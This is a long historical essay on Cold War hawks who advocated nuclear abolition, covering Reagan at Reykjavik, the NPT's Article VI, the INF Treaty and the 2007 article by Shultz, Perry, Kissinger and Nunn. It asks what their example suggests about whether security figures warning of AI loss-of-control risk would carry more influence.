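# Cold War hawks who called for nuclear abolition, and what their example suggests about defence figures who warn of AI risk

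## What did it mean for a Cold War hawk to call for nuclear abolition?

Nuclear abolition means eliminating every country's nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, few people with real influence over American policy treated it as a goal to work toward. The best-known exception was Ronald Reagan, president from 1981 to 1989, who built up American forces against the Soviet Union and also called for abolition. He discussed the idea with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at their 1986 summit in Reykjavik.

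Twenty years later four retired officials took up the idea again. George Shultz and Henry Kissinger had both been secretary of state, Shultz under Reagan and Kissinger under Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford. William Perry had been Bill Clinton's secretary of defense, and Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. In *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 4 January 2007, they asked the United States to lead the way towards abolition by stages (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2007). They were proposing to eventually eliminate the weapons at the centre of the strategy they had spent their careers running.

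### Deterrence and mutual assured destruction

That strategy was deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening an unacceptable response. A deterred enemy may be able to attack but holds back for fear of retaliation.

Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, gave a clear official account of how nuclear deterrence works in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, delivered in San Francisco in September 1967. He defined the aim as "assured destruction", the ability to do unacceptable damage to any aggressor even after absorbing a surprise first strike. For that to work, enough weapons have to survive the strike and get through the enemy's defences. The enemy also has to believe that they would, and that the victim would really fire them. McNamara said an aggressor must face the certainty of suicide, for his whole society and not only his army.

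McNamara also said that the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers buried in the ground, 41 submarines carrying another 656 launchers, and about 600 long-range bombers, roughly 40 percent of them always on high alert. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT). By his reckoning, 400 of these would destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The alert force alone carried more than five times that number. He justified such margins by the need to plan for the "worst plausible case", in which the Soviet Union had struck first.

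When two enemies both have this ability, the result is mutual assured destruction. Neither can attack without bringing on its own ruin, so in theory neither does. Donald Brennan, a strategist who thought the arrangement irrational, chose the name with its abbreviation, MAD, in mind.

Deterrence theory has the odd consequence that each side's safety depends on the other side's confidence that it can hit back. If one country could destroy all of its rival's missiles in their silos, or shoot down whatever was left, it might think it could fight and win, and the rival would have a reason to fire early. By this logic a submarine that nobody can find makes both countries safer, and a very good missile defence may make both less safe. The theory also depends on an enemy who can be frightened and on machines and officers that don't make a fatal mistake. The four thought deterrence had been essential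 in the Cold War, and they argued against relying on it afterwards largely because they doubted that those two conditions would hold.

### Arms control and abolition

Arms control means agreeing to limit weapons while keeping some of them, as in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I. The United States and the Soviet Union began these talks in November 1969 and had two agreements by May 1972, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a summary by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. The Interim Agreement capped each side's long-range missiles on land and on submarines, and both governments pledged not to dig new silos for the land-based ones. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side to 200 interceptors, later 100, and the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the signing adds that each could place them in only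 two areas.

Neither agreement weakened deterrence, and the second was meant to protect it. It allowed so few interceptors that neither country could hope to block the other's retaliation.

One has to go back to 1946 for a serious official proposal of abolition. In June of that year Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* describes a plan for an international authority that would control every dangerous atomic activity in the world, and license and inspect all other nuclear projects. Once that authority was in place, nobody would build any more bombs and the existing ones would be disposed of. The order mattered because the United States, the only country with bombs, would keep them until the inspectors were at work. The Soviet Union was unwilling to give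 up its veto, and it abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946, on the grounds that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The U.S. Department of Energy's *International Control*, an official history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. By then Soviet scientists were working as fast as they could on their own bomb.

The inspectors were there because a country that gives up all its nuclear weapons needs to be very sure what the others have or could quickly build, and this has been a problem for every abolition proposal since. Under arms control each country keeps the means to hit back, so a rival gains little from minor cheating. If every country disarmed, a rival that had hidden ten bombs, or could rebuild ten faster than anyone else, would hold a great deal of power.

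In October 1946 Richard Tolman, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb programme, wrote a classified analysis of what would follow if the United States simply stopped making bombs. People inside the American government could still treat that as a practical question. According to *The "Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture" (1946)* (2012), a historical post about Tolman's memo, the idea became unthinkable within a few years for people in positions of influence and stayed so for much of the Cold War.

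### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1968 the American government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which committed it to work towards nuclear abolition. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July of that year and came into force in 1970. Almost every state has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never have.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. The other parties promise not to acquire them and accept inspections to prove it. All parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Under Article VI, every party, including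 the five, undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards a halt to the arms race "at an early date", nuclear disarmament, for which the article sets no date, and a separate treaty on "general and complete disarmament". This last term means giving up armaments of all kinds under international control.

People usually describe the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain in which most countries forgo nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five nuclear states will disarm. The drafting history partly supports this description. According to a book review published by the Arms Control Association, the nuclear states' first drafts dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons, and the articles on peaceful energy and disarmament came in once non-nuclear states joined the negotiation. But the reviewer disputes the book's stronger claim that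 the treaty was a contract with three equal purposes.

Most American officials treated the disarmament promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty as distant, and its wording left them room to. Christopher Ford, then a US nonproliferation official, made the case in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007). States flatly "undertake not to" acquire weapons, but Article VI requires only that they pursue negotiations, which they can do honestly even if the negotiations fail. The words "at an early date" apply to ending the arms race, not to disarmament. The treaty's preamble also places the elimination of nuclear weapons under a treaty on general disarmament, after international tension has eased, so on Ford's reading governments can keep their warheads until then without breaking their word.

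Ford also relies on the history of the negotiations. In the mid-1960s, India and Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) pushed for a treaty that tied non-proliferation to actual cuts. The Americans and the Soviets refused, arguing that the link would defeat both aims. Mexico then proposed good-faith negotiations towards a list of specific measures, and the final text of March 1968 kept the good-faith wording but dropped the list. Gerard Smith, an American negotiator, said that Article VI "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement". Ford was defending his own government's record, and his article should be read with that in mind, but the drafting history he cites does show that states asked for firm commitments and didn't get them.

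Deterrence was the reason behind the legal argument. American diplomats had explained in 1962 that no nuclear state would give up its deterrent without confidence that potential aggressors were disarming too. Ten months before the treaty signing, McNamara had told his San Francisco audience that "every future age of man will be an atomic age". An official who believed that could sign Article VI sincerely without expecting to see it carried out.

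There was also little pressure at home to honour Article VI. TIME's *The Nonproliferation Treaty*, written when the treaty was new, called the article's aim "still barely even a dream". The anthropologist Gusterson (2007) writes that the nuclear states went on to treat the article as "decorative language with no force". In 1988 he asked a leading weapons designer at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory about the American commitment to end the arms race, and the designer told him that the treaty contained no such commitment. One designer's remark is weak evidence about a whole government, but Gusterson adds that even the American anti-nuclear movement of the 1980s ignored Article VI and based its case on the danger of war.

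Governments without nuclear weapons saw the matter differently. In *Disarmament*, written before the treaty's 2005 review, the nonproliferation scholar Lawrence Scheinman agrees that there was no timetable and that disarmament was the longer-term goal, but stresses that the non-nuclear states never accepted a permanent division between those with the bomb and those without. In 1996 the International Court of Justice partly took their side in a non-binding advisory opinion that Article VI obliges states to conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament as well as pursue them. Ford's article is largely an attack on that opinion. In 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, but the two sides soon disagreed about whether it was unconditional or had to wait for general disarmament.

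The four read the treaty more as the non-nuclear states did than one might expect. They wrote that under it, the states that possess nuclear weapons "agree to divest themselves of these weapons over time". Ford argued in the same year that the United States had made no such commitment.

That quarrel continues. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time running, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026); the main sticking point was language about Iran. Earlier drafts had called on the United States and Russia to start negotiating a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the call was gone from the text by the end. It also cites a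 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate of 12,241 warheads worldwide in January 2025, nine-tenths of them American or Russian.

### Hawks, doves and unexpected messengers

Hawks were known for favouring military strength and a hard line towards adversaries, and doves for favouring negotiation and restraint, though these labels were rough. A hawk could support arms control and still be considered a hawk. Nixon, who made his name as an anti-communist, signed SALT I and could defend it as a way of keeping deterrence stable. Abolition was much harder to defend that way, because it would eventually remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. A hawk who called for it was also treating the disarmament commitment in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as work to begin, while most of his former colleagues regarded it as an aspiration.

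Being a hawk is different from having security credentials, meaning a record of senior work in defence, diplomacy or intelligence that makes a person's judgement on security carry weight. A newspaper columnist can be a hawk without such a record, and a former arms negotiator with an excellent one may be known as a dove. The four men who wrote the 2007 article all had security credentials, but how hawkish each had been is less clear.

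An unexpected messenger is someone who argues for a position that listeners do not expect from people of that background. A sceptic learns very little from a peace campaigner's call for abolition, because the campaigner would have made it anyway. If a former secretary of defense makes the same call, the sceptic may wonder what he saw in office that changed his mind, and will find it harder to call him naive about the country's enemies. This is the reasoning behind the claimed hawk's advantage, which is that a hawk who backs restraint wins more support for it than a dove who says the same. The claim sounds plausible but could easily be false, because a hawk's old allies may decide that he has changed sides and treat him as another dove.

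Gusterson touched on the problem in a column published four days after the article by the four, which it doesn't mention. Activists were citing Article VI against a planned overhaul of the American weapons plants. He thought they would get nowhere by telling Americans that the plan violated the spirit of a forty-year-old treaty, and that they needed to give Americans "more reasons of their own". The four argued chiefly on grounds of American security, and their records gave them credibility on that subject.

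### Why people who worry about AI look to this case

Some people fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and that this will lead to loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Many of the warnings come from AI researchers and the heads of AI companies. A defence minister can dismiss the researchers as knowing nothing about security and the company heads as having something to sell. It is harder to dismiss a retired general or former intelligence chief with no stake in the industry on either ground. People who warn about AI therefore want to know whether a warning has more influence when it comes from the defence establishment. The four are an unusually well-documented case of senior security figures publicly supporting a cause that officials had long thought unrealistic.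 If they changed what governments did, it makes sense to put a lot of work into persuading similar figures to speak about AI. If they mostly won respectful attention, the same work might do more good elsewhere.

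## Was Ronald Reagan a nuclear abolitionist?

Ronald Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and he said so both in speeches and in private to the Soviet leader. He also spent heavily on new ones. He revived the B-1 bomber, which Jimmy Carter had cancelled, pressed Congress to pay for the MX missile, and sent Pershing II and cruise missiles to Western Europe under a plan that NATO governments had agreed before he took office. Admirers and critics disagree about how his arms buildup fit with his wish for abolition, and which he would have given up if he had to choose.

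### Why an abolitionist would build more weapons

On 23 March 1983, near the end of a speech about his military build-up, Reagan proposed a system that would destroy ballistic missiles in flight. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Reagan said such a defence could open the way to eliminating the weapons themselves. Four days later he offered to share it with the Soviet Union, according to The Nation's *The Old and New Shapes of Nuclear Danger*, a left-wing magazine's sympathetic account of his abolitionism. In his 1984 State of the Union address he said the only value in having nuclear weapons was to make sure nobody used them, and asked whether it would not be better "to do away with them entirely".

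Right-wing critics of mutual assured destruction had argued for decades that a country could fight and win a nuclear war. Reagan also disliked the doctrine, but in 1985 he and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that nobody could win such a war. His objection to the doctrine was moral. In 1986 he told Gorbachev that the rules of war he had grown up with protected civilians, but the only defence against missiles was now a threat to slaughter masses of other people.

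Paul Lettow argued in a 2005 book that Reagan's arms build-up served his aim of abolishing nuclear weapons. According to a summary by Harvard Law School (2005), where Lettow was then a student, he held that Reagan developed a visceral opposition to nuclear weapons in the 1940s, never lost it, and expanded the arsenal because of it. According to a review of the book, Publishers Weekly's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons*, the plan was for an arms race to push the Soviet Union towards bankruptcy. A working missile defence would then make every nuclear weapon negotiable, and the United States would share the defence with the Soviets and other countries.

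Lettow interviewed four of Reagan's six national security advisers and both of his defense secretaries, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. They were looking back on a Cold War their side had won, and could easily have remembered a good deal of improvisation as a plan. The documents are better evidence. In *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a lecture at the conservative Heritage Foundation, Lettow (2006) lists directives, memos, speech drafts and summit transcripts declassified by then.

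Martin and Annelise Anderson take a similar view. In describing their book on Reagan's decisions as president, the Hoover Institution treats persuading the Soviets to cut their arsenals as his main accomplishment and credits him with a "vision of a world safe from nuclear weapons". Martin Anderson had worked in Reagan's White House and later endorsed the 2007 article by the four, so he was well informed but hardly neutral. The phrase is also ambiguous, because a country with a perfect missile shield might feel safe from nuclear weapons that still existed. It is often hard to tell from Reagan's speeches whether he meant that kind of safety or the kind that comes from abolition.

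A sceptic can explain most of Reagan's public statements without assuming he was an abolitionist. In the early 1980s a mass movement called for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop adding to their arsenals. Reagan called it "a dangerous fraud", but according to The Nation public support for his nuclear build-up fell from 80 percent to 20. In 1984 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, wrote to him with some glee that SDI and abolition had thrown the left into "an absolute tizzy", because opponents now had to defend mutual assured destruction. After leaving office, Reagan recalled that SDI would make the Soviets see that they could not afford to build missiles and defences at once. If this was the whole story, Reagan talked of abolition to sell SDI, and used SDI to strain the finances of a rival that was short of money.

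That reading explains Reagan's speeches well but is less convincing for what he said in private in Iceland, where he had no voters to impress and went further than the written offer his staff had given him.

### Two days in Reykjavik

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by 2000, and in September he asked Reagan for a quick meeting. The Americans expected little from it. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton 2006), a collection of declassified papers from both governments, includes a State Department briefing book whose writers hoped at best for a compromise on ballistic-missile warheads, between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet 6,400. A Soviet specialist at the National Security Council predicted in a memo that Gorbachev would be "coy". The same day, Gorbachev told his own staff to prepare proposals with "breakthrough potential".

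Gorbachev presented his proposals on the morning of 11 October. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he offered to halve strategic (long-range) weapons, including substantial cuts to the heavy Soviet missiles that most worried Washington. He would remove all medium-range missiles from Europe if the Americans did the same, and he would stop insisting that British and French forces be counted in the balance. In exchange, both countries would promise not to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty for at least ten years, and not to test space weapons outside a laboratory during that time.

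At lunchtime Shultz and his team met in a secure enclosure at the American embassy. Shultz recalled in his memoirs that Gorbachev was laying down "concession after concession", a passage that appears in a footnote to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that afternoon. Paul Nitze, who had advised presidents on nuclear strategy since Harry Truman, called it the best Soviet proposal in twenty-five years. Richard Perle, a hawkish Pentagon official, pointed out that the Soviets could move their medium-range missiles to Asia and bring them back at any time.

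Reagan replied that SDI would make abolition possible. He proposed a new treaty under which both countries would research defences. Whichever succeeded first would test its system in front of the other's observers and then share it, and both would eliminate their ballistic missiles before either deployed a shield. He thought this sequence addressed the Soviet fear that a shielded America could strike first and block the retaliation. Gorbachev didn't believe the United States would share its system. He said it would not give the Soviets oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories, and that handing over high technology would be a second American Revolution. Reagan answered that if he thought other countries would not get the benefits, he would give up the project.

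Experts argued through the night, and on Sunday morning the two leaders settled the main numbers for medium-range missiles. Neither side would keep any in Europe, the Soviet Union could have 100 warheads in Asia, and the United States could have 100 on its own territory. Neither man moved on missile defence. Reagan asked why the world should live under the threat of nuclear weapons for another ten years if the two of them had decided to eliminate them. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that session, he also compares SDI to a gas mask. He said that governments had outlawed poison gas after the First World War, but people kept their masks, and the gas came back.

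The two sides began the final session that afternoon with similar drafts, both of which would halve strategic weapons by the end of 1991. Over the following five years, the American draft would eliminate all ballistic missiles but leave bombers and cruise missiles, while the Soviet draft would eliminate every strategic weapon. Reagan considered bombers less dangerous because they were slow, whereas missiles arrived within minutes. He told Gorbachev that in ten years they would both return to Iceland, each with his country's last nuclear missile, and throw a party for the whole world.

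After an hour's break Gorbachev asked why the American text covered all strategic weapons in its first stage and only ballistic missiles in its second. Reagan said he had thought the Soviets cared mainly about ballistic missiles. He then asked whether Gorbachev meant reducing everything, including cruise missiles and battlefield weapons, and said it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that. "Let's do it," said Shultz, who twenty years later organised the conference that led to the article by the four. Reagan suggested that their negotiators in Geneva draft an agreement for Gorbachev to sign in the United States, and Gorbachev agreed.

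This account follows the U.S. State Department's *Cold War* (1986), a declassified memorandum by the American note-taker Tom Simons. The memorandum is a second version, which is unusual for such a document and may reflect worry in Washington about how people would later interpret the talks, but it still contains the exchange. The Soviet transcript contains it too. In the U.S. government translation, FBIS's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1993), Reagan proposes getting rid of all nuclear explosive devices by the end of the ten years. Savranskaya and Blanton compared the two governments' records of the whole summit and found differences of wording and detail but no direct contradictions.

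Gorbachev immediately raised the ABM Treaty, and the agreement fell apart over it. He wanted the text to confine research and testing to the laboratory. Without the word "laboratory", he argued, the Americans could test anywhere and claim to be obeying the treaty, and the Soviet Union would be scrapping its missiles while its rival built a system that could neutralise them. He said people in Moscow would call him a fool. Reagan said that research eventually had to move outside the laboratory, and that he had promised Americans he would not give up SDI. Gorbachev said he would sign in two minutes if Reagan would ban tests in space. Reagan asked him to give way as a personal favour. Gorbachev replied that buying more American grain would be a favour, but this was a matter of principle. They gathered their papers and left. In the Soviet transcript, but not the American one, Reagan says he thinks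 Gorbachev never wanted an agreement.

Reagan had already agreed not to deploy any defences for ten years, so confining SDI tests to the laboratory for the same period might have been a fairly small further concession. His refusal is the best evidence that he valued SDI more than abolition. He had a serious argument, that a shield would protect a disarmed country against a cheat with a few hidden bombs or a madman who built some later. But in the last hour he argued mainly from politics. He told Gorbachev that the most outspoken American critics of the Soviet Union were "kicking his brains out" and that he would be "badly hurt" at home if he gave way. He may have exaggerated to win the point. If he meant it, concern for his standing among hawks limited what he could accept in exchange for abolition.

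Reagan was an abolitionist in that he sincerely wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons and was ready to negotiate towards that goal. But he would not accept abolition without missile defence, and few experts thought a full defence against a large arsenal could work.

Gorbachev may also have held out for more than he needed. His scientists had already told him that extra warheads and decoys could defeat SDI cheaply. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, the Soviet leadership was discussing on 30 October whether to permit tests in the air and at ground sites, though still not in space. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, became public soon afterwards.

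### How Washington took it

Reagan had almost no support for abolition inside his government. According to The Nation, the 1983 speech appalled nearly all his senior officials, because they thought an impenetrable shield and a world without nuclear weapons were both impossible. *The Power of Wishful Thinking*, The New York Sun's review of Lettow's book, likewise says that Reagan frightened some of his more hard-headed aides almost as much as he frightened critics in Western Europe. By The Nation's account, hawkish aides at Reykjavik had given him the narrower offer on ballistic missiles to head off his abolitionism.

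On 13 October, in his televised *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986), Reagan described the American offer as the elimination of all ballistic missiles by 1996. Twelve days later a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, read reporters some of Reagan's remarks about eliminating all nuclear weapons. The White House replied that the two sides had discussed the idea but that the Americans had "never formally tabled" it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Dispute Reagan's Iceland Position*. The reply was technically true, since the written offer covered only ballistic missiles, but it was misleading. Simons had written up Reagan's spoken agreement ten days earlier, and Bessmertnykh's quotations closely match the transcript that Moscow published in 1993.

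On 3 November Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 250, on how to follow up the summit. Robert Linhard, a National Security Council official who had been at Reykjavik, wrote most of it. He kept the goal of eliminating ballistic missiles but left out everything Reagan and Shultz had said to Gorbachev in favour of abolition. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected even to that goal, warning that giving up the missiles would require large increases in spending on conventional forces.

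The Joint Chiefs' objection reflected the situation in Europe, where NATO used the threat of nuclear retaliation to offset the Soviet army's advantage in numbers. West European governments depended on that threat most directly, and they had asked for the American medium-range missiles, as Reagan reminded Gorbachev at the summit. Abolition would have removed this protection and left the Soviet divisions in place. The White House acknowledged the problem when it said that abolition would have to wait for cuts in conventional forces. An ally or a fellow hawk could therefore agree with Reagan about the horror of nuclear war and still think that he had nearly made a disastrous bargain.

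Iran-Contra then drove down Reagan's approval ratings and forced out his national security adviser, John Poindexter, whose successor had no interest in abolition. Pursuing abolition in office led Reagan, a hawk, to lose control of his own policy. His officials could not change his mind, but they wrote the instructions, and he signed a paper that omitted the most ambitious thing he had agreed to. If he had cared about abolition above everything else, he would presumably have noticed the omission and objected.

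### What survived in the 1987 treaty

The medium-range proposals from Reykjavik became the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in Washington in December 1987. The Reykjavik terms would have let each country keep 100 medium-range warheads outside Europe, but the treaty required both to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. The treaty allowed them to keep the nuclear explosives from the warheads.

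The INF Treaty was an arms control agreement that removed one class of missile and left deterrence in place, with thousands of long-range weapons still on each side. But many historians now think better of the Reykjavik summit than the leaders' faces suggested as they left. The historian Raymond Garthoff, in *Reykjavik Summit*, calls its exchanges a breakthrough in strategic arms control. The State Department historian James Graham Wilson, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume VI, Soviet Union*, credits the summit with propelling the talks on the INF Treaty and on START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. START limited each country to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers, the figures Reagan had proposed to Gorbachev on the summit's first afternoon.

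In the United States a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate approved the INF Treaty on 27 May 1988 by 93 votes to 5, and four of the five opponents were conservative Republicans.

People who believe hawks have an advantage in winning support for treaties cite this vote as evidence. Nine years earlier Jimmy Carter, whom hawks considered weak, had signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range weapons, and the Senate never voted on it. Reagan had been one of its prominent opponents. Part of a hawk's advantage may be that he isn't leading the campaign against the treaty. A Democratic president who signed the INF Treaty in 1987 might well have faced someone like Reagan arguing that the Soviets always cheated and that Western Europe would be defenceless. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 had a good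 deal to do with the Senate's failure to ratify SALT II, and Reagan faced no comparable crisis.

The rival explanation is that Gorbachev gave the Americans a treaty that almost any president could have got through the Senate. The terms were close to those that Reagan's government had proposed in 1981 and the Soviets had rejected. The Soviet Union destroyed more than two missiles for every one the Americans destroyed. On the first morning at Reykjavik, Gorbachev agreed to leave British and French weapons out of the deal, and the following year he gave up the Soviet missiles in Asia. He had insisted at Reykjavik that his proposals were a single package, so there could be no deal on missiles without one on SDI. He dropped that condition in 1987, and Reagan got his treaty without giving up any SDI tests.

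Reagan's admirers reply that his build-up and SDI had forced these concessions. Pressure may have contributed, but Gorbachev also wanted to end the Cold War and free money for reforms at home, and he had his own plan for abolition. Savranskaya and Blanton, in a later book of summit transcripts described by the National Security Archive (2016), argue that the meetings set off a process of learning on both sides. That would be hard to reconcile with the view that Reagan simply wore Gorbachev down.

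Gorbachev's concessions do more than Reagan's reputation to explain why the Senate had a treaty to vote on. Reagan's reputation probably increased the majority, and it may have helped more than the lopsided result suggests. With 98 senators voting, the treaty would have failed if 28 of its supporters had switched sides, or roughly two-thirds of the Republicans who voted for it. It is easy enough to imagine that many Republicans opposing a treaty sent by a Democratic president in an election year. A single Senate vote can't separate the effect of who proposes a policy from the effect of its terms, as experiments that vary only the proposer can. The Senate also never voted on what Reagan and Gorbachev had discussed in that last hour, so nobody knows how many Republicans would have followed Reagan in supporting abolition.

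## What did the four ask for?

George Shultz had encouraged Reagan and Gorbachev when they discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons at Reykjavik. He took up the idea again exactly twenty years later, on 11 and 12 October 2006, when he and the physicist Sidney Drell held a conference at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. They published its papers as *Implications of the Reykjavik summit on its twentieth anniversary* (2007). North Korea had tested its first nuclear weapon two days before the conference opened.

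Several participants had been thinking along these lines for years. Drell and James Goodby, a retired diplomat, had written a book on the spread of nuclear weapons in 2003, with a foreword by Shultz. In April 2006 Max Kampelman, who had led Reagan's arms negotiators in Geneva, published an article in the New York Times called "Bombs Away". According to the Global Security Institute's *GSI eNewsletter* (2007), participants wrote the joint statement at the conference, with Goodby and another former negotiator, Thomas Graham, taking active roles. The institute, which campaigns for disarmament, told supporters in the newsletter that the four had endorsed everything it and like-minded groups had been working towards for years.

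Very little in the article was new except the names on it. The Los Angeles Times' *‘The Partnership’ review*, which covers a later book about the campaign, says the article surprised the nuclear world because of who was making the argument.

A note below the article listed Drell and sixteen other participants who endorsed its view. One of them, Admiral William Crowe, had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff when they objected to Reagan's plan to give up ballistic missiles. Rozanne Ridgway had been an American negotiator at Reykjavik, Jack Matlock had been Reagan's ambassador in Moscow, and John McLaughlin had been deputy director of the CIA. The list also included Roald Sagdeev, a Soviet physicist who had advised Gorbachev.

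### Why the four thought deterrence was getting worse

The four accepted that deterrence still mattered to many states that feared other states, and they did not say it had been a mistake. But they wrote that relying on nuclear weapons for deterrence was becoming "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective".

The hazard came from the growing number of nuclear states. The United States and the Soviet Union had spent decades building safeguards against accidents, misjudgments and unauthorised launches, and had learned from mistakes that they survived. A new nuclear state would start without that experience. The number of relationships that can go wrong also grows faster than the number of states. Two nuclear states make one pair, and the nine that had the bomb by 2007 make thirty-six, though most of those pairs have no quarrel.

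The four argued that terrorists were making deterrence less effective. McNamara's version of deterrence worked only against an enemy with a society to lose. A group with a stolen bomb and no territory has nothing comparable to lose, and the four thought terrorists were increasingly likely to get a bomb.

These are good reasons to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and to guard the materials for making them. They are less obviously reasons for the United States to give up its own weapons. Someone who believed in deterrence could accept every danger on the list and still conclude that America should keep its arsenal and help everyone else secure their uranium.

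The four used the Non-Proliferation Treaty to link disarmament to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They wrote that non-nuclear states had grown sceptical that the nuclear powers were sincere about disarming. They argued that if the nuclear powers worked together towards abolition, their efforts to stop North Korea and Iran would carry more weight. The 2007 article offers no evidence for this, and it is probably the weakest step in the argument. A government that wants a bomb because it fears its neighbour may not care how many warheads the United States has. The claim is more plausible for third countries. Washington needs their inspectors, customs officers and United Nations votes to isolate a government that is trying to build a bomb.

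To show that abolition was a respectable goal, they quoted four heads of government: Eisenhower, Kennedy, Reagan and Rajiv Gandhi of India. The article quotes no peace campaigners or dissenting scientists.

### The eight steps and the goal

The four wanted the United States to begin by working intensively with the leaders of the other nuclear states. Shultz and colleagues then listed eight steps on which those governments should seek agreement:

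1. Change the way countries deploy their weapons so that leaders have more warning time, which would reduce the danger of an accidental or unauthorised launch.
2. Keep making substantial cuts to the nuclear forces of every state that has them.
3. Eliminate short-range weapons designed for deployment near a possible front line.
4. Start a process with senators of both parties to ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions and which the Senate had rejected in 1999, and persuade other key states to ratify it.
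5. Provide the highest possible security for weapons, plutonium and highly enriched uranium everywhere.
6. Get control of uranium enrichment, and guarantee countries a supply of reactor fuel at a reasonable price.
7. Stop making nuclear material for weapons anywhere, and remove weapons-usable uranium from civilian trade and research.
8. Try harder to resolve the regional conflicts that lead states to seek the bomb.

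The first step deals with missiles that crews can launch within minutes. A president warned of an incoming attack may have to decide whether to fire his own missiles before they are destroyed, and the warning may be wrong. According to the Hoover Institution, Perry told a second conference there in October 2007 that early in his government service he had received a false alarm of 200 Soviet missiles heading for the United States.

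The sixth step concerns uranium enrichment plants, which can make fuel for power stations or, if they run the process for longer, material for a bomb. A country with its own plant is therefore partway to a weapon. If it can rely on buying fuel abroad, it has less reason to build a plant and less of an excuse for having one.

A government could carry out all eight steps and still keep enough warheads for assured destruction. Someone who opposed abolition but wanted fewer accidents and less unsecured plutonium could support the whole programme, which raises the question of why the four tied it to abolition.

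The four wrote that people would not see the steps as fair or urgent without the goal of abolition, or see the goal as realistic without the steps. These are claims about how others will react, so they can be at least partly checked. The record before 2007 counts against the strongest form of the first claim, because the INF Treaty and START removed thousands of weapons without binding their parties to abolition. The claim is more convincing for steps that require something of countries without nuclear weapons. A government that has to give up its right to enrich uranium, or accept more inspectors, will want to know what the nuclear states are giving up.

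The second half is easier to believe. Kampelman told the 2007 conference that the principles of the American Constitution had also seemed idealistic when its founders wrote them. But the founders had a government to put their principles into practice, while the four were private citizens asking governments to act. Their list of steps that officials could start immediately made the request harder to dismiss.

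The 2007 article has only one sentence on what to do about a country that cheats, a problem that had troubled every abolition plan since Baruch's. It calls for "effective measures to impede or counter" threatening nuclear conduct but doesn't say what those measures would be.

### From the mountain top to the laboratories

The second Hoover conference, on 24 and 25 October 2007, discussed the steps in groups, with one session on cutting and moving forces and another on controlling weapons and fuel, according to its agenda, *Reykjavik Revisited* (2007). At a dinner discussion Kissinger recalled reviewing nuclear war plans as national security adviser and finding them hard to recommend. Nunn said he had always supported a strong defence during the Cold War and believed it had prevented all-out war, but that it was now time to start on eliminating nuclear weapons. Shultz read out a letter from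 Nancy Reagan about her husband's hope for a world without them. In *Toward a nuclear-free world* (2008), published on a website about Russia's nuclear forces, a participant in both conferences wrote that it was good to see that even the "cold-war stalwarts" could discuss elimination seriously.

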